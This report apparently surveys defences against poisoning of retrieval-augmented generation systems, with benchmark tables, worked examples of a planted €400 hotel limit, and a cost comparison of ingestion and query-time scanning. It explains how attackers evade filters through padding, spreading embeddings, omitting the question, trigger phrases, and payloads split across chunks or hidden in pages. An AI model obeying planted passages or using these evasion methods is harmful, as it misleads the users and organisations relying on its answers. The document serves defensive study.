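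RAGDefender does much worse if the attacker plants only one passage. If n is one, it finds the most similar pair of passages and removes one of them. That pair could easily be the travel policy and the expenses handbook, because both contain the figure €150. Clustering always produces two groups with at least one passage each, so the estimate is never zero, and RAGDefender removes at least one passage even when all of them are clean.

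For questions that need several passages, Kim and colleagues skip the clustering. They set n to the number of passages whose average and median similarity to the others both exceed the corresponding figures for the whole set.

RAGDefender's own tests on Natural Questions used four planted passages for every clean one. Attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded 89% of the time with no defence and 2% with RAGDefender. When nobody was attacking, RAGDefender reduced Gemini's accuracy by 2% and didn't change the other models' accuracy. When the attacker wrote the planted passages to be less similar to each other, attacks on MS MARCO succeeded 97% of the time with no defence and 15% with RAGDefender.

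The same experiments suggest that RAGDefender also removes many clean passages. In the four-to-one test, each question had 20 planted passages and five clean ones. RAGDefender estimated 21.4 planted passages on average and detected 94% of the actual 20, or about 18.8. If it removed as many passages as it estimated, then on average 2.6 of those removed were clean, or about half of the five. The model could still answer correctly most of the time because only one of the five clean passages held the answer. RAGDefender also gave much less protection inside BlendedRAG, another RAG design, where it reduced the average attack success rate only from 90% to 62%. Kim and colleagues say that performance may become inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages, and that they have no proof that planted passages always cluster.

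Because these filters look for repetition, deleting the target question from the planted passages barely affected them. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender on PoisonedRAG's passages, with ten candidates per question. TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when they didn't. RAGDefender removed 88.4% with the question and 83.0% without it.

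But TrustRAG would seem less effective to a user than it does from its figures. Kumar and Sahaym ran it on the top five passages chosen by a retriever called Contriever. For 86 of the 100 questions, all five passages were planted. TrustRAG removed every passage for 84 questions, leaving the model with nothing to read. This prevents the false answer, but the employee doesn't get the right answer from the company's documents either.

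Making the planted passages longer had a much larger effect. On a collection of medical abstracts, TrustRAG's first stage caught every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym then padded those passages to the usual length of an abstract with sentences from the collection, and the filter missed 78.1%. When they shuffled the words of the padding into nonsense, it missed 82.7%, and the retriever still returned 96% of the passages. The padding therefore didn't need to be coherent to get passages past the filter. The different padding probably made the planted passages less similar to each other, so they no longer formed a tight group.

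A filter can look for contradictions instead of repetition, but this may favour the attacker. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented the contradiction filter from ReliabilityRAG, a defence designed for web search. It compares passages in pairs and keeps the largest set with no contradictions. In the Berlin example, that set would be the five planted passages and the three that don't mention the limit, so the filter would remove the two passages with the right answer. On Natural Questions, their version missed 93.5% of the planted passages and removed 45.8% of the clean ones.

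### What happens when a passage is missing

The most direct test of a passage's influence is to generate the answer again without it. *RAGuard* (2026), a separate defence from Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, includes such a check. As Kumar and Sahaym describe it, the check removes each passage in turn and keeps the passage only if the answer stays the same. For k passages, the model must generate k + 1 answers.

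This check works well against one planted passage that overrides several genuine ones. If a single passage gives €400 and the model repeats that figure, deleting the passage brings the answer back to €150, so the check catches it. With five planted passages, deleting one leaves four, the answer stays at €400, and all five pass. The check can also remove a correct passage. If the travel policy is the only document that gives the Berlin limit, deleting it changes the answer, so the check flags the policy.

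*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, an isolate-then-aggregate method. The system divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer the question once for each group, and combines the answers into one, without having to decide which passages are suspicious.

If the retrieved passages are split into m groups and the model answers from each group separately, a passage can influence only its own group's answer, because it never appears in the prompt for any other group. With p planted passages, at least m − p of the answers are therefore unaffected by the attacker. This holds whether the planted passages contain false facts, hidden instructions or anything else, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

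Combining the answers is the difficult part, because correct answers in ordinary language can be worded differently. If the question is which mountain is highest, a model's answer might be "Mount Everest" or "Sagarmatha", and a simple count would treat these as different answers. RobustRAG has two algorithms for combining free text, but a plain vote is enough to show what the guarantee depends on.

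With one passage per group, the ten passages in the Berlin example would produce five answers of €400, two of €150 and three saying that the passage doesn't give a limit, so €400 would win the vote. In general, if g passages lead to the correct answer on their own and the attacker has planted p, the correct answer wins only if g is greater than p. Here g is two, so the correct answer would win against one planted passage but not two. The three passages about breakfast, booking and Munich don't help, even though they are clean.

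With larger groups, the model generates fewer answers, but each planted passage can influence a larger share of them. If the system pairs the ten passages, five planted ones could end up in five different pairs and influence every answer.

The guarantee therefore holds only if few of the retrieved passages are planted, which a defender usually can't check. PoisonedRAG's standard attack breaks this assumption. In Kumar and Sahaym's test with Contriever, an average of 4.79 of the top five passages were planted. Pathak and Sharma make the same point about their own attack, which fills all ten places.

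As expected, RobustRAG does poorly when its assumption doesn't hold. Kim and colleagues tested it on MS MARCO with equal numbers of planted and clean passages, where only one clean passage held the answer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 78% of the time with RobustRAG and 2% with RAGDefender. On Natural Questions, with four planted passages for each clean one, attacks succeeded 84% of the time with RobustRAG. These results don't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, which doesn't cover such cases, but they show that RobustRAG gives little protection against an attacker who can add a handful of documents.

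### How many clean passages the filters remove

Most questions in a working system face no attack, so a filter's effect on clean passages matters in everyday use. Yet 12 of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

That count is slightly harsh. Their detailed list has a plain "no" for ten of the 21 evaluations, which is still a lot. The other two in the count must come from three less clear cases: RobustRAG, which doesn't remove passages and so has no such rate; DRS, the outlier test, which gives only its target rate; and RAGDefender, which gives a related figure for one collection.

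Kumar and Sahaym measured the rates on four collections, each with planted PoisonedRAG-style passages. The table shows the share of clean retrieved passages that each filter removed.

| Filter | Rate it aims for | Natural Questions | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 10% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
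| RAGDefender | None | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | None | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% | 24.4% |
| Contradiction filter | None | 45.8% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 42.0% |

RAGuard's average is close to its 10% target, which is the sum of the rates for its tests. They flag 5% of clean passages for an unusual difference in perplexity, 2.5% for high perplexity and 2.5% for high similarity. If the system retrieved ten clean passages, it would lose about one of them. RAGuard retrieves extra passages to replace those it removes, but the replacements may be worse. The similarity test removes the passages closest to the question, and in a clean collection those are often the ones that contain the answer.

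TrustRAG removed an average of 24.4% of clean passages, but the rate varied widely between collections. It was 1.4% on the medical collection and about two thirds on the financial one. The filter's 0.9% miss rate on the financial collection is much less impressive given how many clean passages it removed there. Financial documents repeat the same phrases and table layouts, which may be why a filter that looks for repetition removed so many. A company with many standard contracts or forms could have the same problem.

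The perplexity filter removed almost no clean passages, but on Natural Questions it missed every planted passage, whether or not the passage began with the question. A language model wrote PoisonedRAG's passages in fluent prose, so another language model assigns them low perplexity.

These rates come from questions with planted passages among the candidates, and could be higher or lower for ordinary questions. If all ten candidates were clean and one of them was enough to answer the question, RAGDefender's rate would be at least 10%, since it always removes at least one passage.

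AUROC doesn't show any of this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym trained a detector on features such as passage length and overlap with the question. On the medical collection, it missed none of the planted passages. After they padded those passages with shuffled words, it missed 98.6%, although its AUROC was still 0.953. RAGuard had the same AUROC on the original Natural Questions passages and missed 19.1%. Kumar and Sahaym's detector had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so its threshold was wrong for longer ones, but it still usually scored planted passages higher than clean ones. With a threshold that removed 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1% of the padded ones.

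A defender can fix a bad threshold by accepting more false alarms, as long as the detector still ranks passages well. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the difference in length, the detector's AUROC on the medical collection dropped to about 0.5, which is chance level, so no threshold could help. However, the retriever returned only 18% of those altered passages, so most couldn't have done any harm.

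The study discloses several important limits. The researchers re-implemented seven of the published defences, including RAGuard. Only TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender were also run as released, and RAGDefender used a smaller embedding model than in its own paper. Each collection had 40 evaluation questions and between 21,000 and 34,000 documents, whereas research in this area commonly uses millions of documents. The thresholds for RAGuard and the perplexity filter came from at most 200 clean passages, so few that a 99th percentile is just the second-highest score.

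Kumar and Sahaym wrote the planted passages for the medical, financial and legal collections themselves, using PoisonedRAG's template, and they treat the detection results on those collections as upper bounds. The passages for Natural Questions came from the attack's authors, so the test that deletes the question is the most reliable part of the study.

They also withdrew some earlier claims. A previous draft led with the finding that padding defeats perplexity filters, but padding made of shuffled words did not. RAGuard, for example, missed 51.9% of passages padded with real sentences and none of those padded with shuffled words, because fluent prose lowers perplexity and nonsense raises it. Their method for predicting which benchmarks are too easy, based on passage length and whether the question appears, predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons. They claim that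 it works for whole collections but not for particular defences. They don't recommend their own detector, because an attacker who could query it got 97.7% of planted passages past it.

### How often people ask the question

In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) proposed the gate that rejects hubs at ingestion. Two months later they published an attack on the gate and a proof showing why ingestion checks of this kind can't stop the attack. Kumar and Sahaym call that proof the coverage bound.

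The attacker picks a target question and creates ten documents whose embeddings lie in a narrow cone around it. In the experiments, each document had a similarity of about 0.98 to the question, and about 0.68 was enough to enter the top ten. The ten documents therefore filled the top ten, but the gate had admitted them because each was relevant to very few of the sample questions.

Checking the documents as a group is also difficult because genuine uploads can look like attacks. When a company uploads ten genuine documents on a niche subject, their embeddings also form a small cluster in an area with few sample questions. Pathak and Sharma prove that no rule can reliably separate the two cases using only the documents and a set of sample questions. If a rule cannot distinguish an attack from a niche upload, it flags both equally often, so a rule that refuses 1% of niche uploads would stop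 about 1% of attacks. Their best classifier did little better, stopping 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

They say that this defeats every ingestion-time filter, but their proof doesn't cover provenance checks or checks on a document's wording, such as a fluency filter. A fluency filter wouldn't help anyway, because the attack also works with fluent text. But the proof presumably doesn't cover a check that compares the claim of €400 with trusted documents either, and that check might well catch the attack.

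Pathak and Sharma say that demand for the target question does separate an attack from a niche upload. Their reasoning seems to be that an attacker chooses a question that people will ask, while a niche upload mostly answers questions that hardly anyone asks. The documents look the same when they arrive, and the difference appears only once people start using the system. The bound doesn't apply to a detector that observes the questions, because the proof assumes a rule with no information about demand. A detector that runs at retrieval can use that information, which is how theirs caught every attack.

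Kumar and Sahaym describe the escape more loosely, as observing the query. But a screener that receives the Berlin question and ten passages can't tell how many people ask that question unless it also keeps a record of earlier questions. RAGuard, TrustRAG and RAGDefender don't keep one. Kumar and Sahaym also acknowledge that a filter judging passages one at a time can't handle a group of passages that each look harmless, and the coordinated attack uses such a group.

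A defender can also learn which questions are likely before any retrieval happens. A company with a log of last year's questions knows that employees often ask about hotel limits, so it could examine new documents on that subject more carefully when they arrive. The log wouldn't help with questions that nobody has asked before.

The perfect detection rate probably depends on the clean uploads in the test being ones that few people ask about. Companies often add documents because many people are asking about a topic. If the HR department uploads ten pages about a new parental leave policy in the week it takes effect, the pages will form a tight cluster around a popular question, just as an attack would. An attacker could also choose a rarely asked question, such as one that only the finance director asks, once a quarter, before approving a large payment.

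## Which poisoning attacks does each check catch?

Each kind of attack leaves its own trace, which a defender may be able to see when the document arrives, when somebody asks a question, at both points or at neither. In the table, "argued" marks a verdict based on reasoning alone.

| Attack | Ingestion scan | Query-time screen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | Catches most, with a trained classifier | Catches most, with a trained classifier | The wording gives it away without the question |
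| Passages that repeat the target question | Misses, unless it already has the question (argued) | Catches | Only the screen can compare passage and question |
| Machine-optimised strings | Unreliable | Unreliable | Odd wording shows at both stages, but attackers can optimise for fluency too |
| One fluent false document | Catches only claims that other documents contradict | Depends on the model and the defence | The text reads like a true one |
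| Several documents that support one another | Catches near-copies that arrive together | Catches tight groups, misses more when they are spread out | Copies have similar embeddings |
| Documents that act only on a trigger phrase | May catch the payload but not the trigger (argued) | Catches most, on general-knowledge questions | The passage surfaces only when someone uses the phrase |
| Documents that make the system refuse | Catches orders, may miss excuses (argued) | Catches most, on general-knowledge questions | The passage steers the model away from answering |
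| Passages built to surface for many questions | Catches broad ones, misses single-topic ones | Misses, unless it keeps a log (argued) | Popularity shows only across many questions |
| A payload divided by chunking | Catches only if it reads the whole document (argued) | Misses unless it receives every piece (argued) | No single chunk looks harmful |

### A benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences

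Several of the query-time verdicts draw on *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 attacks against seven defences. The system retrieved five passages for each question and passed them to GPT-4o-mini. Each type of attack targeted 100 questions for which the system didn't give the attacker's answer beforehand. The table shows how often eight of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions.

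| Planted text | No defence | Perplexity filter | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG: false claims | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| Instructions to give a false answer | 94% | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG: a false "update" | 88% | 89% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Instructions to refuse | 85% | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
| Generated text that leads to a refusal | 87% | 88% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
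| AgentPoison: trigger phrase | 99% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 49% | 2% |
| BadRAG: trigger phrase | 35% | 35% | 15% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Phantom: trigger phrase | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The perplexity filter doesn't use the question, so its column also gives a fair idea of how the same test would perform at ingestion. InstructRAG adds instructions to the prompt that tell the model to be sceptical. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with what it learned in training. The TrustRAG column is for the complete system, which first removes passages that are too similar to each other, then those that conflict with the model's own knowledge.

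TrustRAG's results in the table are strong, partly because two features of the test favour it. First, the test seems to have planted five similar passages per question, which gives TrustRAG a group to find. The benchmark's retrieval score reaches 1.00 for some attacks, and it couldn't exceed 0.33 with only one planted passage among five results.

Second, the questions are general knowledge, so GPT-4o-mini can probably answer many of them without any documents. It couldn't do that for a company's hotel limits. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran TrustRAG with no attacker present on NeoQA, whose questions are about invented news events that a model can't have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% the model scored with no documents. They tried ten similarity cut-offs between 0.10 and 0.99,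 and accuracy never rose above 12.6%. On HotpotQA, an older general-knowledge benchmark, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. In a company system, a low attack success rate for TrustRAG might mean only that it removes most of the passages.

### Plain instructions

Instructions planted for the model appear in the document's text, so a scan at ingestion or a screen at query time can look for them. Rai's classifier caught about as many planted instructions without the question as with it, which suggests that a defender gains little by waiting for the query. A perplexity filter doesn't help, because planted instructions can be fluent. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, instructions to give a false answer succeeded 94% of the time both with and without the filter.

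A general-purpose safety model seems to do worse than a trained classifier. Jung and colleagues had one read each retrieved passage alongside the question and decide whether the passage was legitimate evidence. Attacks that planted a single passage of instructions still succeeded 25–40% of the time, across three language models and three question sets. CorruptRAG, which contains no instructions, succeeded 51–74% of the time against the same filter.

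Newer models don't reliably ignore planted instructions either. *DenialRAG* reports that one such passage worked on 50% of Natural Questions targets with Mistral-7B, a small open model, 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 54% with the later GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.2, InstructRAG cut the rate to 16% and AstuteRAG to 9%, but TrustRAG only to 76%, presumably because one passage can't form a suspicious group.

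### Passages that repeat the target question

Zou and colleagues' 2025 attack, PoisonedRAG, plants five passages per question. Kumar and Sahaym cite a success rate above 90%, but Zhang and colleagues got 62% when they re-ran it on Natural Questions. They think the gap probably comes from the language model, since the original experiments used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available.

The released attack passages begin with the target question, so a screener can look for it. Jung and colleagues tested a check that slides a window as long as the question along each passage and removes the passage if any window scores above 0.8 for similarity to the question. With this check, PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and the one-passage instruction attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on every model and question set. With no attacker, the check lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on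 two of the question sets and by about three points on MS MARCO. When the researchers rephrased the question inside the planted passages, they replaced the string comparison with a small language model that looked for paraphrases, and the attacks succeeded about 6–8% of the time.

An ingestion scan could run the same check only against questions already in a log.

The passages in *DenialRAG* also begin with the target question, so a simple check for it would probably have removed most of them. None of the five defences tested in the paper includes this check.

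But Kumar and Sahaym's test showed that the attacker can leave the question out and lose little in retrieval. Jung and colleagues' attack, also called CamoDocs, omits the question and succeeded 26–78% of the time against their question check. When they put the question back in, the rate fell to 6–12%. The check is still worth having because avoiding it puts the attacker at some disadvantage, but it doesn't test whether a passage is true.

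### Machine-optimised strings

Some attackers use an optimiser to choose words that make a passage rank high in the results or push the model towards an answer. The resulting text can read like gibberish, which software can measure as high perplexity without knowing the user's question. Scanning at ingestion and screening at query time should therefore catch it about equally well.

The perplexity filter and a filter based on the size of a passage's embedding both did badly in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The version of PoisonedRAG that optimises its text against the retriever succeeded 64% of the time with no defence and 63% with the perplexity filter. An attack that uses an optimised passage to make the system refuse succeeded 59% of the time with no defence and 63% with the same filter. The embedding filter did no better. One likely reason is that a short optimised string contributes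 little to the average over an otherwise fluent passage.

Attackers can also optimise poison for fluency. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write poison and penalised it for text that was hard for another model to predict. On a set of questions about the Harry Potter books, the poisoned passages had an average perplexity of 13.1, against 23.4 for the genuine documents. Without the penalty, the poisoned passages averaged 64.1. A filter that flags only high perplexity will let the fluent version through. A defender could also flag unusually predictable text, but this would probably catch a lot of standard contract wording.

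The documents in CamoDocs may be easier to spot. The attack swaps some words for others chosen by their effect on the embedding, and a fluency step only partly repairs the damage. In one example, a passage about a musician mentions Skype, Snapchat and "PowerShell Syndrome". The average perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model, was 401 with the fluency step and 739 without it. These figures aren't comparable with Confundo's, which come from different text and perhaps a different model. The main comparison of seven defences doesn't include a perplexity filter, so it's only a guess that an ingestion scan would stop many of these documents.

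### One fluent false document

Three attacks each use a single false document. CorruptRAG presents the true answer as out of date. AuthChain supports the false answer with invented experts or institutions. DenialRAG names the true answer and dismisses it as a common mistake. None of this is suspicious in itself. For example, a genuine revision of the travel policy might also explain that the limit has gone up and that older pages still give €150.

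At ingestion, the most useful evidence is a trusted document that contradicts the claim. Patil's register of numbers relies on such contradictions, but it works only for claims that appear in more than one place. A scanner could also check whether the record a passage cites exists. I know of none among these studies that measured this check, and it may flag honest documents that cite records the company doesn't hold.

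A query-time check can't catch a single planted passage by looking for near-copies, because there are none. When Jung and colleagues tested the CorruptRAG attack against the TrustRAG defense, the attack succeeded 30.0% of the time with one planted document per question and 8.3% of the time with ten.

*DenialRAG* has the most detailed results for this kind of attack. The researchers planted one passage of at most 100 words per question and tried five defences. Four act on the retrieved passages or the answer, and the fifth rewrites the question before retrieval. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Natural Questions.

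| Model | No defence | Rewritten question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 8% | 62% |

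AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-5.2 but did not protect DeepSeek-V4, although both are recent models. A defender who changes the language model therefore has to test the defence again. The success rate also depends on the attack. With no defence, GPT-5.5 gave DenialRAG's false answer 44% of the time and CorruptRAG's 76% of the time.

RobustRAG does best here because the attacker controls few of the retrieved passages, which is the defense's main assumption. The attack may not cause all of the remaining successes. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, five very different attacks all had success rates of 34–39% under RobustRAG. The researchers counted any response that contained the false answer as a success, even if it only mentioned that answer in passing. Jung and colleagues got much worse results for RobustRAG against a single CorruptRAG document, with attack success rates of 20–74%.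 They tested the version that combines keywords from the separate answers, and they used a different variant of CorruptRAG and a different scoring method. In their tests, a plain majority vote over the separate answers limited the same attack to a success rate of 11–22%.

The number of correct documents in the collection may matter as much as the defence. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of each question set by adding more texts that contain the right answer. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then 3%, and CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. In the original collection, the system retrieved only one correct passage for most questions. A hotel limit that appears in ten company documents is harder to falsify than one that appears in a single policy, and an ingestion scan could also compare new documents with those ten.

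### Several documents that support one another

Planted documents that repeat one claim tend to have similar embeddings. Pathak and Sharma's batch test uses this similarity at ingestion, so it can catch the documents only if they arrive together. TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender use it after retrieval.

Attackers can respond by making their documents less alike. CamoDocs joins a false passage to ordinary text on the same subject in each of its ten documents, and alters the ordinary text so that the documents' embeddings spread out. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 23–29% of the time against TrustRAG, compared with about 8% for PoisonedRAG. Most of the improvement came from spreading out the embeddings. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, CamoDocs succeeded 28.7% of the time with this step and 11.5% without it.

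Spreading planted documents widely makes the retriever less likely to return them, a tradeoff that Jung and colleagues express as an identity. The average squared distance from the documents' embeddings to the question equals their average squared distance to their own centre, plus the squared distance from that centre to the question. Documents that lie further from their centre therefore lie further from the question on average, unless the centre moves closer to the question to compensate. Even then, their average squared distance to the question can't be smaller than their average squared distance to the centre.

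This probably explains why CamoDocs isn't always the stronger attack. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, its average success rate over the seven defences was higher than PoisonedRAG's on HotpotQA (63% against 46%), but lower on Natural Questions (35% against 46%) and MS MARCO (25% against 45%).

Under this identity, an attacker's documents can still rank highly without being very similar to each other. In Pathak and Sharma's experiments, a similarity of about 0.68 to the question was enough to enter the top ten. Ten documents at that similarity could have an average similarity to each other of only about 0.40, well below TrustRAG's default cut-off of 0.88. Lowering the cut-off that far would remove many genuine passages, since documents on one subject are often that similar.

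### Documents that act only on a trigger phrase

Some planted documents take effect only when a question contains a particular word or phrase, such as a company's name. The three trigger attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are all designed to make the system refuse such questions.

An ingestion scan can't identify which phrase triggers retrieval. If it probes the index with sample questions and none contains the phrase, the document will seem unlikely to be retrieved. But the document must still contain the text that causes the refusal, and an instruction classifier might flag that text. The benchmark didn't test this because it didn't include an instruction classifier.

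Query-time screening doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. When a query contains the trigger phrase, the planted passage appears among the results, where the screen can examine it. InstructRAG reduced AgentPoison's success rate from 99% to 4%, and TrustRAG reduced it to 2%. Both results are for general-knowledge questions, so the earlier caution about company documents also applies.

The success rate of these attacks varies widely with the type of question and the model. AgentPoison succeeded on 99% of Natural Questions targets but on none of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, although the retriever returned its passages every time. Phantom never succeeded with GPT-4o-mini, despite what Zhang and colleagues describe as a faithful reproduction, but it succeeded 43% of the time with Google's Gemini 2.0. A defender who tests one attack on one model could therefore wrongly conclude that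 trigger phrases are harmless.

Few defences address attacks on questions the attacker can't list in advance, such as those that use trigger phrases or try to extract private content. Xu and colleagues, who separate these from attacks on known questions, found them in 31 of the 64 attack studies they surveyed, but in only 2 of the 56 defence studies and 1 of the 15 evaluations.

### Documents that make the system refuse

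An attacker may only want the system to stop answering. They could plant an order to refuse, which an ingestion scan could catch like any other instruction. They could also plant fluent text that leads the model to conclude that it can't or shouldn't answer. That text may contain no orders, so a classifier trained on orders would probably miss it.

Several defences that act after retrieval work well. On Natural Questions, InstructRAG cut the success rate of planted orders to refuse from 85% to 7% and stopped the generated refusal text entirely. AstuteRAG did nearly as well. With RobustRAG, the orders still succeeded 53% of the time, possibly because passages that don't contain the answer also lead to "I don't know" replies, which count as votes for the attacker. Rewriting the question raised the generated text's success rate from 87% to 97%.

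A screen can also help this attacker block answers. If it declines to answer flagged questions, as the system in *Prevented is Not Protected* does, or removes every passage, as TrustRAG's first stage often did in one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the employee gets no answer. The attacker could then plant crude text that is certain to be flagged. Removing only the suspicious passages avoids this if enough genuine ones remain.

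### Passages built to surface for many questions

An ingestion scan can detect hubs by running sample queries and checking which documents are retrieved for many unrelated questions. Habler and colleagues' scanner found broad hubs this way but missed those that each dominated a single topic.

To a screen that handles one question at a time, a hub looks like any other passage that fits the question reasonably well. To detect the hub, the screen would have to record how often each passage appears and for which questions, and the hub would already have influenced some answers by the time the record looked odd. No experiment here tested such a record on hubs.

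Attackers have moved towards the middle ground between targeting one exact question and targeting all questions. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that optimise passages for a set of related questions, or for a sample of questions users might ask, without needing the exact wording. These passages would be retrieved too rarely to stand out in a general sample of questions, but often enough to be worth planting.

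### A payload divided by chunking

Chunking usually makes poisoning less effective. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier experiments used documents too short to need splitting. In a longer document, a chunk boundary can fall in the middle of the planted passage, and both halves may then rank too low or contain too little to change the answer.

Confundo is trained so that its planted passages tend to survive being cut into chunks. During training, the software cuts each passage at a random point and rewards whichever half works better. With 128-token chunks and three retrieved passages, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time on the Harry Potter questions, against 54% for AuthChain, the next best attack. When Hu and colleagues left out the training for document processing, the rate with the same language model fell to 59%. Confundo's success rate dropped by 7% on paraphrased questions, while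 the other attacks lost 40–50%.

Reordering the retrieved passages with a second ranking model left Confundo's success rate at 78%, and paraphrasing both the question and the passages left it at 73%. A screen that only rewords or reorders text is therefore a weak defence, because the false claim survives.

Confundo's passages stay harmful after being split into chunks, so a scan or screen that reads a single chunk could still detect them. A payload is harder to catch when each piece is harmless on its own. For example, a line on page three of the travel policy might replace all earlier rates with those in Annex B, and Annex B might list €400 for Berlin. A scan that reads the whole document could connect the two, but a scan that scores each chunk separately could not. A query-time screen could connect them only if the retriever returned both and the screen read them together. Hu and colleagues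 didn't test this, so the verdicts in the first table are based on reasoning rather than test results.

### A false document from a legitimate source

Suppose a finance employee who is allowed to edit the travel policy changes the Berlin limit to €400 and adds a sentence saying that older pages are out of date. The signature is valid and the text contains no orders or hidden words. If the expenses handbook doesn't mention Berlin, nothing contradicts the new figure, so the ingestion scan has no basis for rejecting the edit.

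When someone asks about the company's hotel limit in Berlin, the query-time screen receives one passage that answers the question directly and agrees with everything around it. Removing the passage would change the answer, but that would also be true if the limit really were €400. The language model has no knowledge of the company's limits to check the figure against.

Both checks fail because, if the company had really raised the limit, an honest employee could have written the same sentence, signed it with the same key and uploaded it to the same folder. A check that uses only the text, its source and the question can't tell the honest version from the dishonest one. It would need other information, such as a record that the finance director approved the change.

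A website's owner can also be the attacker. Hu and colleagues suggest that owners could use Confundo to poison their own pages against companies that copy them without permission. They built a homepage for a fictional academic and added text that visitors couldn't see. Of 40 questions that a system had answered correctly from the unprotected page, it could answer only 2 from the poisoned one. Comparing the page's source with what a browser displays would expose the hidden text, but not false claims that an owner put in plain view.

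## What does each check cost as the corpus and the traffic grow?

For some attacks, the defender could run the same check at ingestion or at query time. A classifier for planted instructions catches about as many whether or not it sees the user's question, so the choice may depend on cost. The cost of scanning at ingestion depends mainly on the size of the collection, while the cost of screening at query time depends on the number of queries.

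### Two formulas

Let N be the number of chunks in the index and p the price of checking one. The defender pays to scan everything once, pays again for each full rescan (after an upgrade to the detector, for example), and pays for every chunk that someone adds or changes. With r full rescans in a given period, and a share c of the chunks added or changed:

Ingestion cost = N × p × (1 + r + c)

At query time, the defender checks k passages for each of Q questions:

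Query-time cost = Q × k × p

If both placements use the same detector, its price cancels out, and the two placements cost the same when Q = N × (1 + r + c) / k.

Scanning an index of 10 million chunks once takes 10 million checks. Screening at query time with k = 10 takes 10 checks per question, so it reaches the same total after one million questions. That takes 20 days at a company whose staff ask 50,000 questions a day, and 500 days at 2,000 questions a day.

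Rescans and changes to the corpus raise the break-even point. Suppose the defender rescans everything twice in the first year and 5% of the chunks change each month, so c is 0.6 for the year. Scanning then takes 36 million checks, the same number as screening would take at about 9,900 questions a day. Screening would take only 7.3 million checks at 2,000 questions a day, and 182.5 million at 50,000.

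When a system gets few questions, changes to the index can alone make scanning not worth doing. At 2,000 questions a day, screening takes 20,000 checks a day. If 5% of the index changes each month, scanning the changes takes about 16,700 checks a day. Scanning then saves only 3,300 checks a day, and those savings take more than eight years to offset the initial scan. If more than 6% changes each month, scanning the changes takes more checks than screening, so the initial scan is never offset.

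Busy systems can also use more than k checks per question. AWS's price list for AI services, *Amazon Bedrock*, includes retrieval in which a language model plans several searches for one question. With five searches of ten passages each, every question needs 50 checks, and the break-even point in the example falls from one million questions to 200,000.

### Current prices

Cloud companies sell detectors for planted instructions and charge by text length. The figures below assume chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 500 characters of English.

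On August 6, 2026, AWS charged $0.08 per 1,000 text units for its prompt-attack check, where a text unit is up to 1,000 characters. The same check cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units inside AWS's broader content filter. AWS started selling the check separately in June, with the release described in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). As of August 29, 2026, Google Cloud charged $0.10 per million tokens for *Model Armor* after the first two million each month.

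Microsoft also bills its Prompt Shields detector in blocks of up to 1,000 characters. The first 5,000 blocks a month are free, enough to screen ten passages for each of 500 questions. An undated Azure cost guide from the vendor Turbo360 lists the paid rate as $0.38 per 1,000 blocks.

A defender could instead ask a general language model to judge each chunk. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists an introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, valid until December 31, 2026, of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. The table assumes that the judge receives 200 tokens of instructions with each chunk and replies in ten tokens. A model that reasons at length before replying would cost more.

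| Detector | Date of price | One scan of 10 million chunks | Screening per day, 50,000 questions | Screening per day, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, prompt-attack check | August 6, 2026 | $800 | $40 | $1.60 |
| AWS, content filter | August 6, 2026 | $1,500 | $75 | $3.00 |
| Google Model Armor | August 29, 2026 | $128 | $6.40 | $0.26 |
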